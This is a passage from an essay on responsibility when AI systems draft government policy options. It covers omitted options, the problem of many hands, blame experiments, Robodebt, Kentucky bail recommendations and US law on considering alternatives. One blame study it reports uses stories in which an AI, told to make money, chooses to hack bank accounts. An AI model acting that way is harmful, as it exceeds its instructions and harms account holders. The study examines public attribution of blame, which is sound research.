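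That assumption is impossible to verify. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that people are at least as likely to pick the right answer from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one. This weaker assumption gives only a range for the rate of harm. If the system had kept the right answer available in 30 of the 40 decisions that the official got wrong alone, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. The paper's method lets a designer set a limit on harm and find the settings that stay within it. Using data from two studies of human decisions, the researchers found a trade-off between limiting harm and improving accuracy.

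A system that never removes the right answer would avoid this harm, but it could have other drawbacks. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch videos of a delivery drone running into trouble and choose an action, such as flying higher or landing, within seven seconds. The screen always showed six actions, but people could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. In the first nine of ten rounds, the selectable actions always included the one that would save the drone.

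People who could select only one action made more accurate decisions than everyone else, but they had little chance of getting it wrong. They also felt less autonomous than the other groups, and this difference grew over the rounds. They found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. In the main comparison, accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. This may be because people feel more in control when they can see what to do.

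Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken people's sense of moral agency. The drone experiment suggests that officials would feel a loss of autonomy if a system left them a single option. With two options that loss largely disappeared, so a minister choosing among four measures may feel entirely free and not sense that anything is missing. In the tenth round, none of the six actions could save the drone. That is closer to the minister's position, but participants could not propose a seventh action, so the round can't show whether anyone would have thought of one.

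### When nobody agrees on the score

These games are weak evidence for restricting policy options, because everyone agrees on how to score them, for example by whether a square is on fire or a drone has crashed. The scores for road measures depend on weights that reasonable people dispute, so a rule that removes low-scoring measures can leave officials without an option whose low score they might contest. The table applies the margin rule, without its random element, to the transport ministry's four measures. The weights are for lives saved, cost and public acceptance, in that order.

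| Option | Rescaled score, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Rescaled score, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed cameras | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Junction redesign | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Driver education | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Resurfacing | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| Kept with a margin of 0.25 | Cameras and junction redesign | Junction redesign only |

Under the first weights, the minister can choose cameras or junctions, but the second set leaves only junctions and removes the cameras she actually chose. With an ordinary ranked list, she could have looked at the last row and disagreed with the weights. Under the margin rule, she can do so only if someone shows her what was removed.

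The researchers also needed thousands of rounds of the fire game to find the best margin. A ministry decides what to do about rural roads once every few years, waits years for the results, and never learns what the other options would have done. It would have to guess the margin or use one from a different problem. It also could not measure counterfactual harm, since that requires knowing which decisions were right.

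In the fire game, the system had a complete list of burning squares, so a margin of 1 gave players every possible move. For the transport ministry, the same setting would restore only the four measures that the system had scored. A ministry could usefully copy the faded squares and greyed-out buttons, which showed people what they were not allowed to choose. Similar markings on the minister's briefing would show her any measure that a filter had dropped, but not a lower speed limit that the search had never found.

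## How responsibility is divided among ministers, officials and suppliers

At least five people and companies were involved in the transport minister's list: the minister who accepted it, the official who wrote the request, the manager who approved the tool, the supplier that built it, and the company that developed the language model inside it. Parliament can demand an explanation from the minister whoever was at fault, but establishing who was at fault for the missing speed limit is a separate task.

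Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if she had enough control to change it and knew what she was doing or could have found out. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance. For software, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) hold in *Computer Says No* that people can be held responsible only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question a system's decision-making. Read literally, this excuses the whole ministry, because nobody there can follow how a language model composes a list of policy options. But an official can notice that a list of road-safety measures has no speed limit on it without understanding the model.

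### Who could have found the speed limit

The table shows whether each of the five parties meets each condition, and gives a rough guess at what it would have taken each one to find the gap.

| Who | Control over the list | What they knew or could find out | Cheapest way to find the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister | Could send it back | That lower limits exist, but not how the list came about | Ask what else officials considered (a minute) |
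| Official who wrote the request | Chose the wording and settings | The wording, and the usual road measures | Write a list first, or repeat the request (under an hour) |
| Manager who approved the tool | Could refuse it or insist on a trial | Whether anyone had tested it for omissions | Try it on old problems with known options (days) |
| Supplier | Set the databases, merging rules and filters | What the filters and merging rules remove | Test for omissions across many subjects (weeks) |
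| Model developer | Chose the training text and tuning | The model's general leanings, but nothing about this ministry | Broad tests that may never touch rural roads (months) |

Repeating the request takes little effort and can work well. In the earlier example, a lower limit appeared in 40% of the lists, so if attempts are independent, five new ones would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including it at least once. If the official's own wording had ruled the measure out, repetition would be useless. He would also have less excuse, because he knew the wording and controlled it. If the minister's office had told him to word it that way, much of the responsibility would shift to whoever gave the instruction.

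The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that rule, the official and the minister are responsible for the missing speed limit. But a supplier with access to millions of policy documents might take only an afternoon to find a missing measure that no official had heard of. The supplier can also spread its costs over all its customers. If it spent 100 hours testing for omissions and the tool then ran 1,000 searches, the testing would amount to six minutes per search.

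Under Calabresi's rule, whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule is still a fair guide to what ministers, officials and suppliers should each have checked.

### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the "problem of many hands", in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials.

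Thompson preferred to ask of each official whether something she did or failed to do contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. Being one contributor among many is no excuse by itself. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top because this may blame someone who contributed very little, as Bovens also warned. He also rejected spreading it over the whole organisation because this gives nobody a reason to act differently.

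His treatment of ignorance fits the road case well. An official can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely. The manager who approved the tool could not have known that it would omit a speed limit, but he could have known that a language model would eventually omit something important, and he arranged no check.

Without a limit, this standard would put everyone at fault for everything, since lists written by people leave things out too. It is fairer if people are at fault only when they skip an easy check for a likely and serious mistake. The manager then bears considerable fault, and the model developer bears less, because its check would have been difficult and might have missed rural roads anyway.

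Thompson was concerned with officials who knowingly took part in government. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff who use a decision tool often had no say in acquiring it. Their employers may also expect them to work faster with it while still answering for the results. The three researchers worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on a prototype called Vera, which maps who is responsible for what when an organisation introduces such a system, and highlights "responsibility vacuums". A map of the transport ministry would probably show nobody responsible for looking for options that the system missed.

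### Unpredictable machines and responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias took the more radical view that there may be nobody to hold responsible, because learning machines open a "responsibility gap". Makers and operators are held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may follow rules they did not write and cannot predict, so it would be unjust to blame them for the result. In his view, society must therefore either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

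In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson denied that the responsibility gap is inevitable. She argued that whether anyone answers for a machine depends on how people choose to design and use it, and on the duties they attach to it. Peter Königs (2022) asked those who believe in the gap to explain exactly when it occurs, and why anyone should worry if it does.

The missing speed limit supports Johnson's view. Anybody could have run the request ten times and found that most lists left the limit out, even though the contents of any one list were unpredictable. People are often responsible for running a risk even when they can't predict the result, as a driver is when speeding past a school.

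Matthias's argument is stronger if nobody at the ministry or the supplier had heard of the missing option and no affordable test would have revealed it. Perhaps nobody is to blame then. But human advisers have always missed such options, and few people thought that this created a responsibility gap each time.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that the debate has run several problems together. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they separate four gaps, each of which has a version in the road case:

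- **Culpability:** people die on rural roads because of the omission, and nobody had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame.
- **Moral accountability:** the official who passed on the list can't explain his own part in it to a bereaved family, or even to himself.
- **Public accountability:** the minister can't tell parliament why the lower limit was not among her options.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who built and used the system didn't see it as their duty to prevent this kind of harm, or weren't able to.

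A ministry can have one of these gaps without the others. Suppose the official plainly should have noticed that the limit was missing. He is culpable, so there is no culpability gap, but the minister still can't give parliament the explanation, and punishing the official wouldn't supply it. The gap in active responsibility looks the most useful one to work on, because the ministry can close much of it before anybody is hurt, by giving someone the job and the means to look for missing options.

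### The person nearest the machine

Giving someone that job can also go wrong, as Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A control-room light went out when the system told a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. A ranked list can mislead in much the same way when the reader takes the options the system produced for all the options available.

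The official who typed the request is the person in the ministry most likely to end up in the crumple zone. He is also one of the people who could have found the speed limit most easily, so blaming him would be fair if he had an hour to spare, knew that such systems omit things and was free to add a measure. If his manager had given him ten minutes and told him to send up the output as it stood, most of the fault would be the manager's.

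Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends the argument from individuals to rules. Green reviewed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without addressing what is wrong with them.

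The first criticism is less well supported for policy options than for decisions about individuals, which most of the research covers. Even for those decisions, the evidence that people defer to machines is mixed. The second criticism would hold even if officials were excellent overseers, because a department that can say "a person always decides" has less reason to ask whether the supplier ever tested for omissions.

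Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. That seems reasonable for a tool that a ministry buys to generate policy options, but it would be hard to apply to a general chatbot, which the same official might use to draft a speech and to list road measures.

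Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls a similar mistake the "oversight fallacy", which is relying on someone to review the output at the end, when the system's objectives and trade-offs have already settled most of it. Santoro thinks human review preserved accountability when systems only ranked options for officials, and that the problem starts with systems that act continuously, such as one that adjusts a city's traffic lights. He may overestimate how well review worked for ranked lists, because the weights and filters behind the minister's list had also settled a good deal before she read it.

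### Rules that keep staff responsible

Governments have mostly responded by saying that people remain responsible. The Irish Times reports that Ged Nash, a Labour politician, asked Irish ministers about their departments' use of AI. The ministers replied that staff at the enterprise department "remain 100 per cent responsible for all outputs" and that staff at the transport department, which allows AI to produce first drafts of some official documents, are "fully accountable at all times".

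Other Irish departments restrict the tools themselves. The agriculture department doesn't permit AI for policy documents. The public expenditure department lets staff use it for initial background research but not to generate material for memoranda to the government. That rule keeps AI-written text out of the memorandum, but an official looking for ways to cut road deaths finds most of the options during background research. He could still give the minister four measures that a chatbot had suggested, even if he wrote every word of the memorandum himself.

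Australia's guidance on AI in government addresses the problem more directly under the heading *Accountability*. It covers systems that "generate recommended outcomes" and asks agencies to define how the agency or the decision-maker keeps ultimate responsibility. Agencies should also consider whether the decision-maker can override the system, what she needs to know about its limits and how it reaches a conclusion, and what records to keep of her reasoning. These are good questions, but the guidance only says that agencies "should consider" them, so an agency could do that without acting on any of them.

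*Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, New Zealand's guidance on digital.govt.nz, tells staff to involve a person whenever they use generative AI for decisions, but doesn't specify who is responsible. It encourages people to check that outputs are truthful, non-harmful, factual, lawful and non-discriminatory. The minister's list might well pass all five checks. The advice to ask people, as well as the system, for different points of view is more useful here, because a traffic police officer would probably have mentioned speed.

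*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) goes furthest in assigning responsibility to an individual. Under its accountability principle, a specific person answers for each decision to which a language model contributed and can't pass that responsibility to the model. The other CRAFT principles are control, rigour, fairness and transparency. The three Stellenbosch University academics published the principles in July 2026 as advice to policymakers, so they don't bind any government.

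They add that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are in place. Control includes choosing the model and data deliberately and keeping the ability to do the work without the model. Rigour means treating the model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Neither would necessarily bring back a missing option, but the fairness principle might, since under it policymakers should identify which groups, ideas and perspectives the model has under-represented and look for them elsewhere.

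### What a named person needs

Suppose the transport ministry follows CRAFT and names the official who wrote the request. He first needs time. If he receives ten AI-assisted submissions a week and spends an hour checking each for omissions, that takes more than a quarter of a 37-hour week.

The named official also needs the authority to reject a list, or to add a measure that his manager knows the minister will dislike. This is harder to give him than time, because even if a rule grants him the authority, people in his office can quietly take it away. A ministry could get some idea of whether the authority is real by counting how often named officials send lists back. If they have approved a hundred in a row, either the lists are very good or the officials don't feel able to object.

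The official's access to the search matters just as much. If he can see the wording, the sources, the long list and what the filters removed, he can find out whether the system found a lower limit and dropped it. If the supplier shows him only the finished page, he knows little more than the minister, and naming him as responsible makes him a convenient person to blame.

Naming the minister instead would avoid putting the burden on a junior official. The minister has plenty of authority but less time than anyone else in the department.

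### The proposal that went to Australia's Cabinet

Long before chatbots, Australia's Cabinet Handbook expected ministers to take "full responsibility" for the content, quality and accuracy of the advice they put to Cabinet. Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, severely tested that rule. The scheme used automated data matching, not generative AI, and officials wrote the proposal themselves.

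The scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual pay records, averaged over the year. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her $13,000 over 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was out of work. If she didn't respond to the government's letter, or couldn't prove otherwise, the government could demand money she didn't owe.

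Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the account by the Royal Commission into the scheme of how the proposal reached Cabinet. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, devised the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, both departments' ministers received a briefing paper stating that, according to Social Services, the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that the departments should develop the scheme and work on the necessary changes to the law.

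By 3 March the departments had drafted a Cabinet proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor any legal risk. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The proposal therefore never presented Cabinet with the choice between changing the law, against likely opposition in parliament, and giving up averaging and most of the savings. The government's Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

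The Royal Commission held that Morrison had a duty to inquire. He had read in February that the scheme needed legislation, but the proposal now stated the opposite without explanation. The Royal Commission found, in a passage quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that he could not rely on the proposal "without further question" and that Cabinet was misled because he "did not make that obvious inquiry".

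The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading, although it accepted that a minister answers to Cabinet for his department's failings whether or not he is personally at fault. It was investigating whether Morrison and five officials had acted corruptly, and it found that two of the officials had, but that Morrison and the other three had not. One of the two did so by deliberately misleading Social Services staff while the departments were preparing the proposal.

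The commission's reasons would help most ministers. Departments often changed their views while developing a proposal, and ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the heads of both departments that it covered every issue. This proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Morrison wasn't a lawyer, and no other department had objected. The commission based its account of how ministers worked largely on Morrison's own evidence, which nobody had contradicted.

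The two bodies also disagreed about what he would have been told if he had asked. The Royal Commission thought a senior Social Services official would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging. The anti-corruption body thought he would have heard that Social Services now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful. A busy minister could reasonably have accepted the second answer. The first would have given him reason to ask why the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion when the method that produced them had supposedly been dropped. A duty to inquire may achieve little if the minister asks no follow-up questions.

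The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and make clear who is advising on which legal risks. An equivalent for the transport ministry would be a line in the briefing naming the person who looked for measures the system had missed.

Without such a person, the transport minister would have a weaker defence than Morrison had. The argument that ministers may rely on their departments holds only if somebody in the department has done the work and will vouch for it. If the minister relied on her official and the official relied on the system, nobody had looked for a lower speed limit. She also had less reason to be suspicious, because she had only the list, while Morrison had an earlier paper that contradicted the proposal.

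The ministry could ask the supplier for assurances about the system's search for policy options. The supplier could not honestly promise a complete list, but it could promise to test for omissions and to show which options its filters remove. Santoro argues that governments should make suppliers demonstrate safeguards before awarding them a contract, because public authority passes into a system's design at that point.

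A supplier's obligations are to its customer, which may not want to hear what the supplier finds. In 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help fix Robodebt's problems. PwC presented its findings to the minister but never delivered its nearly finished final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had probably told PwC not to deliver it, for fear that it would leak or become public under freedom of information law. A contract for an options tool would be more useful to parliament if it required the supplier to send its test results to the auditor as well as to the ministry.

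## Whom the public blames when AI advice goes wrong

Voters and members of parliament may not divide responsibility the way philosophers and royal commissions do. Critics of AI advice often worry that officials who follow a system can blame it if the decision goes wrong, and that officials who overrule a system and turn out to be wrong will get extra blame. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, the record shows that the judge ignored a precise warning, so following the score would have been safer for the judge.

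Both worries are predictions about how people assign blame. Researchers test them by telling people about a failure, varying who gave the advice, and asking who was at fault.

### The judge and the drunk driver

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, gave Americans a story much like Surden's. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. All respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

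The first experiment pooled two samples totaling 2,765 people. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also put about 6% more blame on a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison. The researchers had predicted that following the advice would reduce blame. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no significant difference.

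These effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, they shrank and were no longer statistically significant. So the algorithm probably did not protect the judge from blame or add much to it.

The second experiment also examined why respondents blamed the judge. Some thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and they assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust, and the extra blame may not exist. When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least.

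In every version of the story, the judge releases someone who later kills. The experiment could not test the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have done no harm, because nobody can observe what that person would have done. The missing speed limit is partly a mistake of the second kind, because it has no identifiable victims.

### Advice as an excuse

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people had to pay to express disapproval, unlike respondents who rate a fictional judge. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to be selfish or to give. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice. Each point they spent took three from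 the person they were punishing.

They spent an average of 5.41 points on a selfish choice made without advice. The table shows what they spent when the person choosing had read advice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Written by a person | Written by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Give some away | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about 13%. Whether GPT-4 or a person had written the advice made little difference. For selfish advice, the punishment is unlikely to have differed between the two by much more than a third of a point. When asked to divide responsibility on a 100-point scale, the evaluators assigned slightly more to a human adviser than to GPT-4 (38 points against 36), but their punishments did not reflect this difference.

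Leib and colleagues found that bad advice is a partial excuse, while Ozer and colleagues found that it is not. One possible reason is that each evaluator in the punishment experiment judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which made it easy to compare someone who followed bad advice with someone who received none. The people who read about the judge saw only one version. Another possible reason is that a judge has a duty to decide, which some respondents mentioned ("they hold the office"), whereas a volunteer dividing £4 does not. A minister is more like the judge in this respect. Neither experiment suggests that an AI adviser is a better excuse than a human one.

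### Public bodies in China and the Netherlands

Results differ more sharply in experiments about whole organisations. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens short stories about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made or helped to make the error than when human decision-makers had made it. This is the best evidence here that a government can avoid some blame by using AI. Respondents blamed the authorities more when they had information about how deserving the victims were, so the public's reaction to a death on a rural road may depend on what newspapers print about the person who died.

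*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by people. They assigned more responsibility when the body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. If the same holds for policy advice, a transport ministry would be blamed less for bad advice from an options tool it bought than from one it built, even though it would probably know less about how the bought tool works.

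The disagreement may reflect differences between the countries or between the harms. Dutch respondents, for example, had lived through the scandal over the childcare benefits algorithm. But an administrative error can also look like a technical fault, which is easy to blame on a machine, while discrimination is wrong whoever commits it. Separating these explanations would require putting the same story to people in both countries.

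### Sharing blame with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four studies in which the AI was a colleague rather than an adviser. About 1,800 people considered a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. Participants rated the human member as more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. The difference held even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues think it arises because people see AI as less autonomous and so less able to bear responsibility. They did not preregister the studies, and all four concern bank loans.

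The result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but the comparison was with a team that had a second person to blame. It shows that software gets less blame than a colleague would, but not that people who use software get more blame than people who work alone, which is the comparison Ozer and colleagues made. An official who used to draw up options with a colleague and now uses a chatbot might take on the colleague's share of the blame.

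Blame also depends on how much the AI decides. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the studies' stories, somebody hacks into bank accounts and empties them. The table gives average blame out of 100 when one party gives an instruction and the other carries it out.

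| Instruction | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money, and person chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

The AI gets most of the blame only when it both chooses and carries out the harmful act. If it only proposes the act, as in the third row, the person who goes along with it still gets most of the blame. The minister's position is closest to that row, although choosing speed cameras is not a crime and her list contained no orders.

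In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants then judged the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI. If people learned that the supplier had never tested its tool for missing options, they might therefore blame the minister less, but they would probably blame the tool about as much as before.

### What Kentucky's judges did

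Officials decide before anyone blames them, so they act on the blame they expect. Bail decisions in Kentucky provide real-world evidence. After an arrest there, a judge talks to a court officer by phone and decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A checklist rated each defendant's risk of missing court or getting rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the checklist stayed the same.

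Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Her data cover about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

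She also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk. Those with 13 points on the checklist counted as moderate risk and got the recommendation, while those with 14 counted as high risk and did not. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard a milder risk label for the lower group. It therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with 14 points.

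Even this may be too high, because the law also made judges consider the risk label, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. If the label explained the whole earlier gap, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, and making every judge consider it would have added 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation, or 29% of the base rate. Albright's own estimate for marginal cases is 30–40%. Ozer and colleagues cite an earlier version of her paper for a figure of about 50%. Albright (2024) still gave that figure, but she has since lowered it.

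These figures measure what judges did. Her explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for them. In her model, a judge demands money bail when

m × B > d × C

where m is the chance that a released defendant misses court or gets rearrested, B is the cost to the judge if that happens, d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and C is the cost to the judge of that. With invented values of 0.15, 10, 0.5 and 2, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release lowers B from 10 to 6, the left side falls to 0.9 and the judge lets the defendant go.

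The results fit this model. If the recommendation had only passed on the checklist's prediction, it should have changed little, because judges could already hear the risk label. But Albright assumed that judges risked only their reputations, and she did not measure how much blame they expected or received. Her direct support for this assumption is a few anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of deference to the legislature, or to avoid giving the reason the law required for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

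If judges did expect protection from blame, the legislature was an unusually good source of it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient decision "may go to the legislature". A minister who follows a chatbot's ranking cannot say that an elected body told her to.

The effect of risk tools on incarceration is also uncertain. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using these tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

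Judges' behavior before elections also suggests that expected blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Judges who feared the voters might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm, so this does not show that they used the recommendation to deflect blame.

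An official might therefore follow a system's advice to avoid blame that the public would not have assigned. But the official could still be right to expect blame from opposition politicians. Unlike survey respondents, they have a reason to exploit a mistake, and they could easily attack a minister for ignoring a computer's warning.

### When the adviser leaves something out

None of these studies tests an AI that generates a set of options. In them, the AI recommends one course of action, shares a task or acts on its own. In the story about the judge, respondents could easily see that the alternative to probation was prison. In the road case, people would learn only after a crash that a lower speed limit had never been on the minister's list. They might excuse her because nobody had suggested it, or blame her more for not thinking of it herself.

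Researchers could test this with a small change to the existing experiments. Every respondent would read that a minister chose speed cameras from a list of four measures, and that people later died on a road where a lower speed limit might have saved them. Half would read that officials drew up the list, and half that an AI system did. Within each half, some would read that the minister asked about other options, and the rest that she did not.

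Another group could read that the minister added the lower limit herself and chose it over the system's first option. In this version, drivers ignored the limit and people died. If respondents blamed her more for that than for accepting the list, ministers would have a reason not to add their own options.

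## The legal duty to consider alternatives and give reasons

Survey respondents can blame a minister for any reason they like, but a judge needs a legal ground to overturn her decision. In the United States, an ignored alternative can be that ground. Federal courts developed this rule over decades, mostly before anyone in government used a language model. (English courts examine option sets mainly through the law on consultation.)

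Most of the cases rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under this law, an agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final decision. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court must set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency thought about what mattered and gave reasons that fit the evidence. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same rule.

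### Airbags and the State Farm decision

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a road safety rule. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit restraints that protect people who do not buckle up, and let them choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. It expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, most of which owners could easily detach. The department's road safety agency was no longer confident that the rule would save enough lives to justify its cost, and withdrew it before it took effect.

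Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, requiring airbags was an obvious answer, and the department had found in 1977 that airbags were effective and worth their cost. Yet the agency's explanation for withdrawing the rule did not discuss an airbags-only requirement. Lawyers argued against such a requirement in court, but the justices refused to accept reasons that the agency had not given when it made its decision.

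The Court listed several ways an agency can act arbitrarily. The most relevant to a list of options is that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". But the justices repeated an earlier ruling that a decision can stand even if the agency did not consider every alternative "conceivable by the mind of man". The case for requiring the department to consider airbags was stronger because the existing rule already allowed them and the department had already found that they worked.

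After the insurers won, the department considered an airbags-only rule in 1984, gave its reasons for rejecting it, and again let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

### Alternatives in environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to consider alternatives to actions such as building a highway or leasing land for drilling. If an action may significantly affect the environment, the agency must publish a detailed statement of its effects and of reasonable alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that the agency may still choose an option that is worse for the environment, as long as it has studied the others.

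Courts give agencies a lot of room to choose which alternatives they consider. An alternative must be feasible, and courts have accepted reviews that compared only the agency's preferred option with doing nothing. They usually dismiss a complaint about a missing alternative if nobody raised it during the public comment period, though the Supreme Court has suggested that some flaws may be so obvious that nobody needs to raise them. Agencies sometimes lose when they ignore commenters' suggestions. In 2024, for example, a federal court in Arizona ruled against an agency that had failed to consider reasonable alternatives proposed by a Native American tribe.

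An agency also shapes the list of alternatives when it states a project's purpose, because it can leave out any that would not serve that purpose. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a federal appeals court held that an agency may not define its purpose so narrowly that only one option could achieve it. But the court let the Federal Aviation Administration compare just two options, approving an airport expansion and doing nothing. An official who tells an AI system to find road measures "without lengthening journeys" is similarly stating a purpose, and a court could ask whether the ministry had a good reason for that condition.

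The Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had faulted the environmental review for not adequately covering the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, because the agency could reasonably treat those as separate projects. It said the courts' only role is to confirm that the agency "has addressed environmental consequences and feasible alternatives as to the relevant ...". It also indicated that a flawed review need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have changed the decision.

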